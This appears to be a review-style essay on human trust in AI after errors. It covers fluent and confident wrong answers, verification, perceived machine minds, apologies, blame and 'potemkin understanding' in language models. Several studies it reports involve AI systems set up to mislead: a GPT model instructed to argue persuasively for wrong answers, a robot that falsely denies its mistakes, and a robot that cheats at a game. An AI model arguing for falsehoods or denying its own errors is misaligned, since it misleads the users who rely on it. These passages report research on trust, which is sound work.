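The participants then learned whether they had done well or badly at the task, and chose an AI or a human source for a final round. Learning that they had done badly didn't put them off AI any more than it put them off humans. The study isn't a replication of the 2015 experiment, because the feedback was about the participants' own judgments, and stock prices are so hard to predict that nobody would regard a failure as an easy mistake. But the results suggest that a poor record lowers people's expectations of an AI system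 less than it lowers their expectations of a person. If so, people were more forgiving of the AI, which is the reverse of algorithm aversion.

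## Why fluent errors cost a system little trust

People can only forgive or punish an error they have noticed. In most experiments so far, participants could see the machine's failure, or the researchers told them about it. But someone who asks a chatbot for the daily limit of a painkiller usually doesn't know it, so they are unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong.

A fourth view is that most users can't check what a chatbot tells them, so they judge the wording instead and don't notice well-phrased errors. People would then lose trust in a chatbot that repeats itself but keep trusting one whose well-phrased errors could hurt somebody. This view needs evidence that good wording makes people believe wrong answers and, separately, that errors don't reduce trust in a system until somebody points them out.

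### How wording stands in for accuracy

A clear, well-organised paragraph takes little effort to follow, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that the content is right. Clarity is a fairly good guide to the quality of human writers' thinking, since muddled writing often comes from muddled thinking, but it is a poor guide to whether language models are right, because they write just as smoothly when they are wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an earlier study in which chatbot users felt confident even when they did poorly. Several thought the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "made sense".

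A confident tone adds to the effect. People who know something usually sound surer than people who are guessing, but a chatbot can state a fact and a guess in the same tone. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a conceptual paper on false output from language models, suggests that an authoritative style may lead readers to trust the text or process it shallowly. Length and detail may have a similar effect, because a long explanation looks as if somebody worked the answer out.

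*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how the tone and length of a language model's explanation affect people's confidence in its answer. The researchers asked 301 people in the US to estimate the chance that the model's answer was right, based on its explanation. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities.

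Much of that information never reached the participants. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75% of the time with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78% with GPT-4o. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but part of this may be due to how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of the selection right. Someone who knew how accurate these models usually are would have overestimated them here too. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

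In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People believed an answer more when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

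Participants had little besides the wording to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They responded sensibly to "I am not sure", so part of the problem is that models seldom wrote it when they should have.

Chatbots also tailor their answers to the question. A chatbot's reply about painkillers can mention the user's age and the wine they had with dinner, whereas a leaflet may leave them wondering whether it applies to them. In McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar says this conversational delivery makes information seem specific to the user. In an earlier interview with Penn State, he said that study participants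 liked having a human conversation with ChatGPT and that this increased their trust.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false information more credible. They expected this style to weaken the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The replies varied in how conversational they were.

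Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. They were also less inclined to think of it as limited in the ways people expect of machines, which may explain the effect, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with somebody. Neither abstract gives an effect size, and participants who found the information more credible may still have disbelieved it.

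The experiment also varied how participants could verify the answer. Some had no way to check it, some saw a small warning icon, some could press a button to check it, and some had to press one before continuing. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the group that had to press the button is the fairer test, but McVerry doesn't report its results separately.

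*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which the credibility of health advice depended heavily on whether it matched people's intuitions, often more than on whether it came from a nurse or an AI system. A fluent error may therefore be most convincing when it matches what the reader expected.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

If a fluent answer feels like knowledge, it should make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step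 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

In four of the experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer, and in the last one it appeared automatically. Three experiments also included groups who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. One of these, with 812 people, also asked participants how confident they were:

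| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payment | 17% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly, no payment | 28% | 10% |
| Answered correctly, payment for accuracy | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence out of 100, no payment | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Confidence out of 100, payment for accuracy | 37.7 | 73.5 |

The other experiments gave similar results. Without payment, people who had AI advice answered 9.2% of questions correctly overall, compared with 27.5% for people who had none. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

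Participants with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Declining less often doesn't fully explain their higher confidence. Even if everyone without AI had reported zero confidence whenever they declined, their average confidence in the answers they did give would have been only about 36.

Participants may still have acted sensibly on a false belief about the AI's accuracy. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above 50%, so anyone who expected the AI to be right 70% of the time should have followed it rather than decline to answer. This AI was far less accurate than that. By a rough calculation from the table, the average paid participant would lose 38 cents over the six questions with AI and 8 cents without it. Payment made people slightly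 more careful, as they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payment.

These results fit the fourth view, but they don't isolate the effect of fluency, because no group received the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant wording. People might have accepted a one-word answer just as readily. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that people trust AI in general or that having any answer available makes them less reluctant to commit to one.

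Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to separating the effect of an answer from the effect of its wording. In one of their experiments, 420 students discussed questions with GPT-4.5 or saw a bare message naming one answer as correct. On the last question, the AI always contradicted a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Students switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a bare message.

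The difference suggests that argument and manner have a large effect beyond that of the answer alone. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which described the bare message as a hint from an "experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner simply as an advisor. The conversations also combined smooth phrasing with invented facts and faulty reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much fluency contributed by itself.

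### When people learn that an answer was wrong

The same experiment tested whether errors reduce reliance. Students first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then went through five of them with the AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Half of the students saw the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often those who had conversations then switched to the AI's wrong answer on the fifth question:

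| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned that the AI had made four errors relied on it much less. Among students who didn't learn this, the AI that had always been wrong was 10 points more persuasive than the one that had always been right, a difference that chance could explain. In another experiment, 128 students never saw the correct answers. On a final question that each student was unsure about, the AI changed their answers 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

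Learning about the errors didn't always stop people from relying on the AI. In a version of that experiment with feedback, students who had just watched the AI get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on the last question. They may have trusted their own guess even less.

In an experiment by Jones and colleagues with GPT-5 and human advisers, people trusted the AI from the start. They accepted its answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for the humans. The researchers had expected people to begin warily and gain trust as the AI proved itself. By the last conversation, the acceptance rate for an AI that had been right every time was 90%, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. A comparison that better controlled for whether the AI was arguing for a true answer suggested a larger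 rise, from 74% to 90%.

Students did sometimes resist fluent errors, however. Among those who had conversations but no feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements on the first four questions when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Students felt sure of their answers to these questions, so many had some knowledge to test the AI's argument against. Yet students who had resisted false arguments were no warier of the AI on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

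People can notice a system's errors and still lose little trust in it. In the experiment with 128 students, those whose AI was always wrong rated it as wrong more often than those whose AI was always right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they followed it just as much.

Students knew from the feedback exactly which answers were wrong, but they also couldn't tell whether the AI was unable to answer correctly or something closer to unwilling. The researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. After four known errors, students thought it about equally likely that the AI was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). People might find ordinary chatbot errors easier to resist, because chatbots usually aren't set up to talk anyone out of the truth.

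### Confident and hesitant errors

A confident tone could count against a system once people find out about an error. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Players saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the outcome.

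For the control group, the percentages were a useful guide. They ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A second group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal questions. The confident errors lowered the average bet to about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Players also became worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% against 89%), and their bets recovered very slowly.

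In another version of the game, the confident errors were confined to one subject, either maths or trivia. Bets on the other subject fell too, though by less. People evidently treated the errors as evidence about the system as a whole, much as in the experiments on human projection.

A third group saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%, and its bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors. But the answers these two groups saw differed in both confidence and correctness. To find out whether confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant ones, researchers would need to compare five of each. The control group's bets rose during the game even though about 30% of the answers it saw were wrong, with fairly low confidence, which hints that hesitant errors reduce trust less. However, that group probably didn't see five such errors in a row.

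The bets also measured whether players knew what to make of the AI's confidence, which is narrower than trust in its answers. A player could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so a low bet meant that the player no longer knew how to interpret that confidence. The AI also gave its confidence as a percentage, while users of ordinary chatbots have only the tone to go by.

Misleading confidence doesn't always harm users. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), altering the confidence an AI system displayed led people to use its advice more and answer more accurately. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so relying on it more usually helped. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this work didn't examine how the altered figures affect people over time. Players in their own game became wary as it went on.

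### When people are free to check

In many experiments on fluent errors, participants have no other way to check the advice. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted using outside sources, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone did. Somebody who knows nothing about a question and can't look it up may do best to accept the chatbot's answer. These experiments therefore show how persuasive an unchecked answer is, but they may exaggerate how often people act on a wrong one in everyday life.

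Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answer to each, which was right half of the time. Participants could use any other source to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. The chatbot was either neutral or warm, and the warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

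People accepted wrong answers even though they were free to check other sources. With other measured factors held constant, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high for the warm chatbot as for the neutral one. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more inclined to agree in general rather than worse at spotting errors.

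Checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the answer was wrong had no detectable effect on checking, as one would expect if fluent errors give readers no warning.

However, about two thirds of participants checked at least one answer on an ordinary website, so experiments that don't allow this leave out something many people do. The share is probably lower in everyday use, because every question in this experiment had a web search button, right answers earned a small bonus, and participants knew that the extension was recording their browsing.

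People who checked answers on more non-AI websites weren't significantly more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were. The researchers had chosen questions for which search results were confusing or contradictory, so a search would probably be more useful for a painkiller's daily limit, which is printed on the packet.

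## Whether seeming to have a mind makes a machine trusted

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether to act on it, and what they think of the chatbot's mind might affect that decision. An error can lower trust directly, because a system that was wrong once may be wrong again. It can also lower trust indirectly, if it makes the system seem to have less of a mind and people trust such systems less.

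Most of the studies of loops, cheating and typing errors didn't test the indirect route, because they measured perceived mind, or something close to it, but not whether it affects trust. That question needs separate evidence.

### Humanlike machines and forgiveness

Many studies of humanlike design support the view that people put more trust in machines that seem to have minds. *Talking body* describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other covered 108 samples of people dealing with robots, chatbots and other AI in services, and also found a positive effect. Humanlike machines also seem to keep more trust after they fail. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes work in which humanlike design made a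 chatbot seem more honest, which made customers more willing to forgive its failures.

Newer experiments are less consistent. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found several in which humanlike features affected trust only under some conditions or not at all. In one, the researchers had to adjust for how competent a system seemed before they found that describing it as human affected whether people took its advice. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) similarly concludes that human-likeness helps only when people also see competence and a shared purpose.

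Human-likeness is also an imprecise measure of perceived mind. When *Humanlike AI Design* let people describe chatbots in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned anything like consciousness, morality or a soul. A humanlike feature may also help for reasons unrelated to perceived mind. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* discusses a partly automated car that signalled uncertainty with a shrugging cartoon character. Drivers who saw the character trusted the car more and calibrated their trust better, but the shrug also signalled when to expect a mistake, and a plain warning light might have done the same.

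### Satisfaction after minor errors

In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this forgiveness. People expect one another to slip up now and then, so a minor error by a humanlike chatbot still seems normal. Users then have little reason to ask what went wrong, and those who don't ask are less likely to react badly. Two experiments generally supported this account. When a chatbot seemed more human, an error disturbed users' sense of normality less, they searched less for a cause, and their satisfaction with the service fell less.

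This is compatible with the theory that people look for a mind when an error puzzles them. But in Brendel's experiments, the system already seems humanlike before it makes an error, and this keeps the error from being puzzling.

Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that perceived humanness also softened the effect of hallucinations, which are information the language model has invented. In the earlier *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024) proposed that humanness could work through how users explain an error or through their desire for social contact. In two online experiments with 252 people, humanness affected satisfaction through the desire for social contact. If that is the main mechanism, users forgive a humanlike chatbot largely because they enjoy its company, and how they explain the error matters less.

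All of these experiments measured satisfaction, not trust. A customer can be happy with a friendly chatbot and still phone the shop to confirm the refund. Satisfaction might even make trust less well calibrated. A customer who never asks why a chatbot got a delivery date wrong won't discover that it gets most delivery dates wrong, and will keep relying on it for them.

### Intelligence and feeling have different effects

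In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured both sides of perceived mind and how people used advice. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 US adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten of these, including reasoning, planning and memory, belonged to what they call intelligence, which is close to agency. The other ten, including happiness, fear and guilt, belonged to experience. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness.

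Before or after these ratings, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The choices really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the advice was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. It differed from their answer on 39% of the questions, and they switched in 58% of those cases.

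The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, the capacity to feel. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who rated its experience higher took less of its advice once the analysis accounted for intelligence. That result is less secure because it only just reached significance in the ordinary test (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis raised the odds that experience belonged in the statistical model by a factor of about 108.

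Consciousness ratings were almost unrelated to switching (r = −0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive relationship. Yet people who gave higher consciousness ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (r = 0.25). A researcher who had only asked about trust would have concluded that seeming conscious makes a chatbot more trusted, but the same people's switching did not show this.

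Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI system as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. Alternatively, the people who see feelings in ChatGPT may take less advice for other reasons. Frequent users of social AI apps such as Replika, for example, gave higher consciousness ratings and took less advice, and they may differ from other people in many ways. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more advice, but they may have called it intelligent because they already found it reliable. The researchers didn't change anyone's view of ChatGPT's mind, so the study can't show what caused what.

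In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) varied a robot's apparent mind by telling 150 participants that it could or couldn't feel pain, and that it could or couldn't plan actions and exercise self-control. Participants then played two games with it for money. In the dictator game, they could give the robot part of a sum and got nothing back, so the amount they gave measured their generosity. In the trust game, the researchers tripled whatever a participant sent and the robot decided how much to return, so sending a lot made sense only if the participant expected a fair share back.

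Participants gave more in the dictator game to robots that could supposedly feel pain, whether or not the robots could plan. They sent more in the trust game to robots that supposedly had agency, meaning they could plan and control themselves, whether or not the robots could feel. This is the clearest causal evidence that the apparent capacity to feel and apparent agency have different effects, and that only agency increases trust.

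It's less clear that the effect has much to do with minds. A robot that can't plan or control itself may also fail to send the money back. Participants could have reacted to its described competence, as they would to a note that a cash machine is unreliable, without thinking of the robot as having a mind.

Other results also suggest that trust depends largely on competence. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions with language models. Perceived competence predicted trust but didn't predict how human the model seemed. Affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) mostly predicted how close people felt to the model. Warmth and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's feelings) predicted both trust and how human the model seemed. The original 2007 survey of mind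 perception grouped recognising emotions under agency, so the result for cognitive empathy doesn't show that people trust a model more if it seems able to feel.

The kind of decision probably matters too. In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) had 49 students choose between clothing designs and between discounts while Cozmo, a toy robot, often recommended the option they had not chosen. Students changed their minds about clothes more often when the robot displayed emotions. In a smaller group of 34, after controlling for people's expectations of robots, the robot swayed choices about discounts most when it displayed a lot of agency and little feeling. The groups were tiny and the attempt to vary perceived agency failed, so this is only a hint that a machine that displays feelings has more influence on matters of taste than on matters of fact.

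### A machine with goals of its own

People may trust one part of agency and worry about another. An assistant's ability to carry out a plan is useful, but a wish to pursue a different plan from the user's is not.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks things up. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. One experiment varied only autonomy, another only sentience, and the other two varied both.

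Describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by about 45 points out of 100, and describing it as autonomous raised them by about 28. Each description also affected beliefs about the other capacity. People who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, though they hadn't been told it was autonomous. Both descriptions generally strengthened the belief that AI systems deserve fair and respectful treatment.

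The two descriptions differed more in how threatening they made AI seem. Describing AI as autonomous increased the belief that it may harm people in all three experiments that varied autonomy, although the effects were small (about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first). Describing it as sentient increased that belief only in the experiment that did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in that experiment assumed a machine with feelings would also be autonomous.

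None of the experiments measured trust, and the questions about harm concerned AI in general rather than Corion. Still, they help explain how agency could raise trust in Oudah's game but raise fear in these experiments. Oudah's robot could control itself, while Corion dropped its assigned work for something more interesting. If people make this distinction, an error should lower trust either because the system seems unable to do the task, and so less competent, or because it seems unwilling, and so appears to have other goals. That would fit the results for the robot that cheated at Battleship, which came to seem slightly more intentional and far less trustworthy.

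### Apologies, denials and promises

How much feeling people see in a machine seems to matter more after an error, when the machine tries to win back trust. In an online experiment, 400 US participants worked in a simulated warehouse with a robot that brought them ten boxes. They checked each box's serial number against the one on a monitor and accepted or rejected the box. In four groups of 80, the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake it apologised, denied it, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. In the fifth group it made no mistakes.

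Before the robot made any errors, participants rated its capacity for feelings and for intentions. The more capacity for feelings they saw in it, the better apologies and denials protected their trust. This link was significantly stronger for apologies than for promises (p = 0.01), but the difference between denials and promises was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The capacity for intentions they saw in it made no detectable difference to how well apologies, denials or promises worked. This is surprising for promises, since a promise means little from something without intentions.

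The researchers explain this by how sincere the robot seems. An apology from a machine that can't feel regret is an empty formula, but people who think the robot is upset may take it seriously. A robot can seem sincere and still say something false, however. In its denials, it claimed to have picked the correct box when the numbers on the monitor showed otherwise. People who saw feelings in the robot were therefore more willing to keep trusting it after a false denial, which is a step towards overtrust.

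The researchers randomly assigned what the robot said but not how much feeling people saw in it. People who readily see feelings in a robot may simply be more receptive to apologies from anyone. The analysis adjusted for people's general tendency to trust, but that may not account for their receptiveness to apologies.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a factual error, invented something or shown bias. They generally preferred an apology that explained the error to an empathic or standard one, though this varied with the person and the situation. The study measured preference, not trust, but an explanation can also help a user predict the next error.

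### Where the blame goes

Blame differs from trust in that it concerns who should answer for what has already happened, rather than what a system will do next. If people blame a machine more because it seems to have a mind, they might blame the people who built it less.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* examines how perceiving a mind in an AI system relates to blaming it, using cases modelled on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people divided the blame among the AI system, its programmer, the company and the government. Each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more blame for the AI system and about 3 fewer for the company.

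Joo then varied perceived mind directly. In a study with 163 participants, some read that the AI system was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. This biography raised ratings of its mind from 2.31 to 3.03 and increased blame for it by about two thirds of a point out of seven. Participants rated each party separately this time, and blame for the people and organisations didn't fall. When 101 people in a third study again had to divide 100% of the blame, the company's share did fall (p = 0.045, one-sided test). Some of the shift away from the company may therefore occur because giving the AI system a larger share of a fixed total leaves less for the others.

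The biography also left participants' trust in the AI system unchanged. This is a rare direct test of whether perceived mind affects trust in a machine that has just failed. But it is fairly weak, because it measured trust with only one question and the failure was so offensive that few people would have trusted the system anyway.

Seeing a mind in a machine can also reduce the blame it gets. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people in Japan play a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer. The researchers overstated what players usually earned, so participants' own results were disappointing, and it was unclear whose choices were responsible. People who saw more agency in the robot tended to blame it less relative to themselves (r = −0.43), while those who saw more capacity for experience in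 it tended to blame it more (r = 0.34). Neither relationship appeared with the computer.

Plausibly, people don't suspect a clever robot of a mistake that could have been their own. Chatbot users are often in this position, because a bad answer may come from the model or from a badly worded question. Someone who thinks highly of the chatbot may rewrite the question several times before doubting the answer.

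Other work makes it hard to predict whether people will blame the AI or the human. Nguyen and colleagues, who found that mock jurors' ratings of AI minds barely predicted the fault they assigned, describe conflicting results for cars. One study found that people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human driver had both erred, while another found that they blamed automated drivers more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people hold a human more responsible when their teammate is an AI system, because they see the system as less free to act independently. If so, a system could seem highly intelligent and still receive little blame.

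In an experiment with AI-suggested replies in a messaging app, however, people seemed to shift blame to the AI. When a conversation went badly, they held their human partner less responsible, and they treated the AI as an agent only in those cases.

### From error to mind to trust

No study seems to have tested the full sequence from an error to a change in perceived mind to a change in trust. Experiments have shown that describing a machine's mental capacities affects how much money people send to a robot, how they assign blame and how threatened they feel, but these experiments varied perceived mind through descriptions rather than errors. The links between perceived mind and advice-taking, and between perceived feeling and the success of an apology, are correlations.

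Researchers have often found no change in perceived mind after poor performance. Kawai's participants rated their partners' minds about the same before and after the disappointing game. In Colombatto's study, the accuracy of the advice was unrelated to ratings of intelligence or experience, even among people who gave the ratings afterwards, but nothing in the quiz showed them which advice was wrong. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) found no significant change in how human a faulty factory robot seemed, but it had fewer than 20 participants, and five who worked with a faultless robot believed they had seen a fault.

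*Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) comes closer to connecting mistakes, impressions of a mind and trust. Faults did not significantly affect trust in a robot that could speak, but they reduced trust in a second experiment without the speech. People also rated the speaking robot as more animate, likeable and intelligent. An impression of a mind could have protected their trust, but so could anything useful or pleasant that the robot said. Also, the drop in trust was significant in only one experiment, which doesn't show that the drops differed.

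Even if errors reduce trust partly by making an AI seem to have less of a mind, this probably explains only a small part of their effect. If an error lowered ratings of a chatbot's intelligence by 30 points out of 100, a huge change, and Colombatto's correlation were entirely causal, people would follow its advice about 9 percentage points less often. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, seeing that the AI had been wrong four times rather than right made a difference of 46 points. The tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but people who know that a system keeps making mistakes have reason enough to stop relying on it, whatever they think of its mind.

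## Whether strange errors show that understanding or a mind is missing

When a machine fails bizarrely, some people not only distrust it but conclude that it doesn't understand what it is doing, or that it has no inner life. The experiments so far show when people draw these conclusions, but not whether the conclusions are right.

Strange errors could tell us different things about understanding and about experience. Understanding something here means having a general way of working out right answers about it, including in new cases, rather than a stock of memorised answers. Errors can be evidence about understanding in this sense because it affects how well a system performs. Some scholars use the word more strictly. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because text doesn't connect words to the world. If they are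 right, a model that learned only from text lacks understanding however well it performs, so its errors don't affect the conclusion.

### Exams for people

An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, but teachers treat a good mark as evidence of understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which tend to show up in their answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way. Someone who defines a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one.

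The paper puts this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation *f* that a person could have:

if *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

No person can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept, but a language model might if it can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

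The paper's tests covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate for guessing.

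The models were also inconsistent. When a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a separate query, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

These results are good evidence that the models could define a concept correctly without being able to use it. They are weaker evidence that the models failed where people would have succeeded, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. The researchers looked at examples of the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make those mistakes. That is easy to believe about rhymes, but less so about some of the other tasks, which involved spotting psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.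 Plenty of students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with the experts about those posts.

One could also object that giving a definition is too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring several correct classifications, but this only modestly improved the models' chance of getting ten more right. Ten in a row is a demanding standard, though, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each question would meet it only 35% of the time.

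The formal argument implies that passing a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model that can err in ways people can't. But it doesn't justify concluding from any odd mistake that the model lacks understanding.

### Gary Marcus and the dead cow

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the stronger conclusion well before anyone spoke of potemkins. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, reports the results of 157 tests from August 2020, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading language model. In one test, GPT-3 advised a lawyer with stained trousers to wear a bathing suit to court. They concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

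In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that larger models would fix such errors. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed, and it got four of them right. Davis pointed out that retesting only the failures could not show where the newer version had become worse.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a response from around mid-2022, Marcus accepted that any given answer was now more likely to be right. But he saw no sign that the systems had acquired the model of how the world works that he thought they lacked. Davis had just asked the newer version when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. Its answer was nine months, with the explanation that a new cow takes that long to be born. Marcus predicted that he and Davis would find many similar failures in GPT-4 within a day.

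His argument depends on how easily he and Davis could find new failures after the old ones had gone, not on the cow example itself. One would expect this if training had added answers without adding a general way of finding them. That is a better argument than pointing to a single strange error, but an ability that is still patchy and improving would also keep producing new failures.

### Performance and competence

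Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to interpret strange failures. They distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In psychologists' experiments, they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on something, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

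Some machine failures have equally ordinary explanations. Image classifiers labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would describe the same pattern as bars and swirls, but the classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "none of these". In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people given a similarly limited choice picked the machine's label more often than expected by chance.

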